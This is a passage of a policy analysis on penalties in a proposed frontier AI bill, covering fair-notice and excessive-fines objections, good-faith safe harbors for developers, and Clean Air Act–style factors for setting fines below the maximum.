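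Unclear standards make large fines harder to defend in court. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against broadcasters because it had not given them fair notice that a brief expletive or moment of nudity could break its indecency rules. A developer could make the same argument about a requirement for "adequate" mitigation if the regulator had never explained the term. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't take all $357,144 from a traveller whose only crime was failing to declare the cash when he left the country. The Court has not decided whether companies have the same protection, but a developer fined a billion dollars for a missing report would have reason to raise the question.

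These objections are strongest against heavy fines for honest mistakes and disputed judgements. They are much weaker when a developer knowingly skips a test, lies about the result or destroys the records, because no developer needs a detailed standard to know that these acts are wrong. ARI's blueprint reflects this difference by protecting developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith. The July bill protects reasonable, good-faith statements in the reports that accompany new models, but has no similar rule for a late incident report or an accidental departure from a framework.

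The July bill also doesn't tell a court how to choose a penalty below the maximum. The Clean Air Act gives courts a list of factors, including how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether the company tried in good faith to comply and how much it saved by not complying. A similar list for frontier AI could count prompt confession in a company's favor. Such a list would work only with a much higher maximum for deliberate violations, because a court can't take away a $500 million gain under a $60 million limit.
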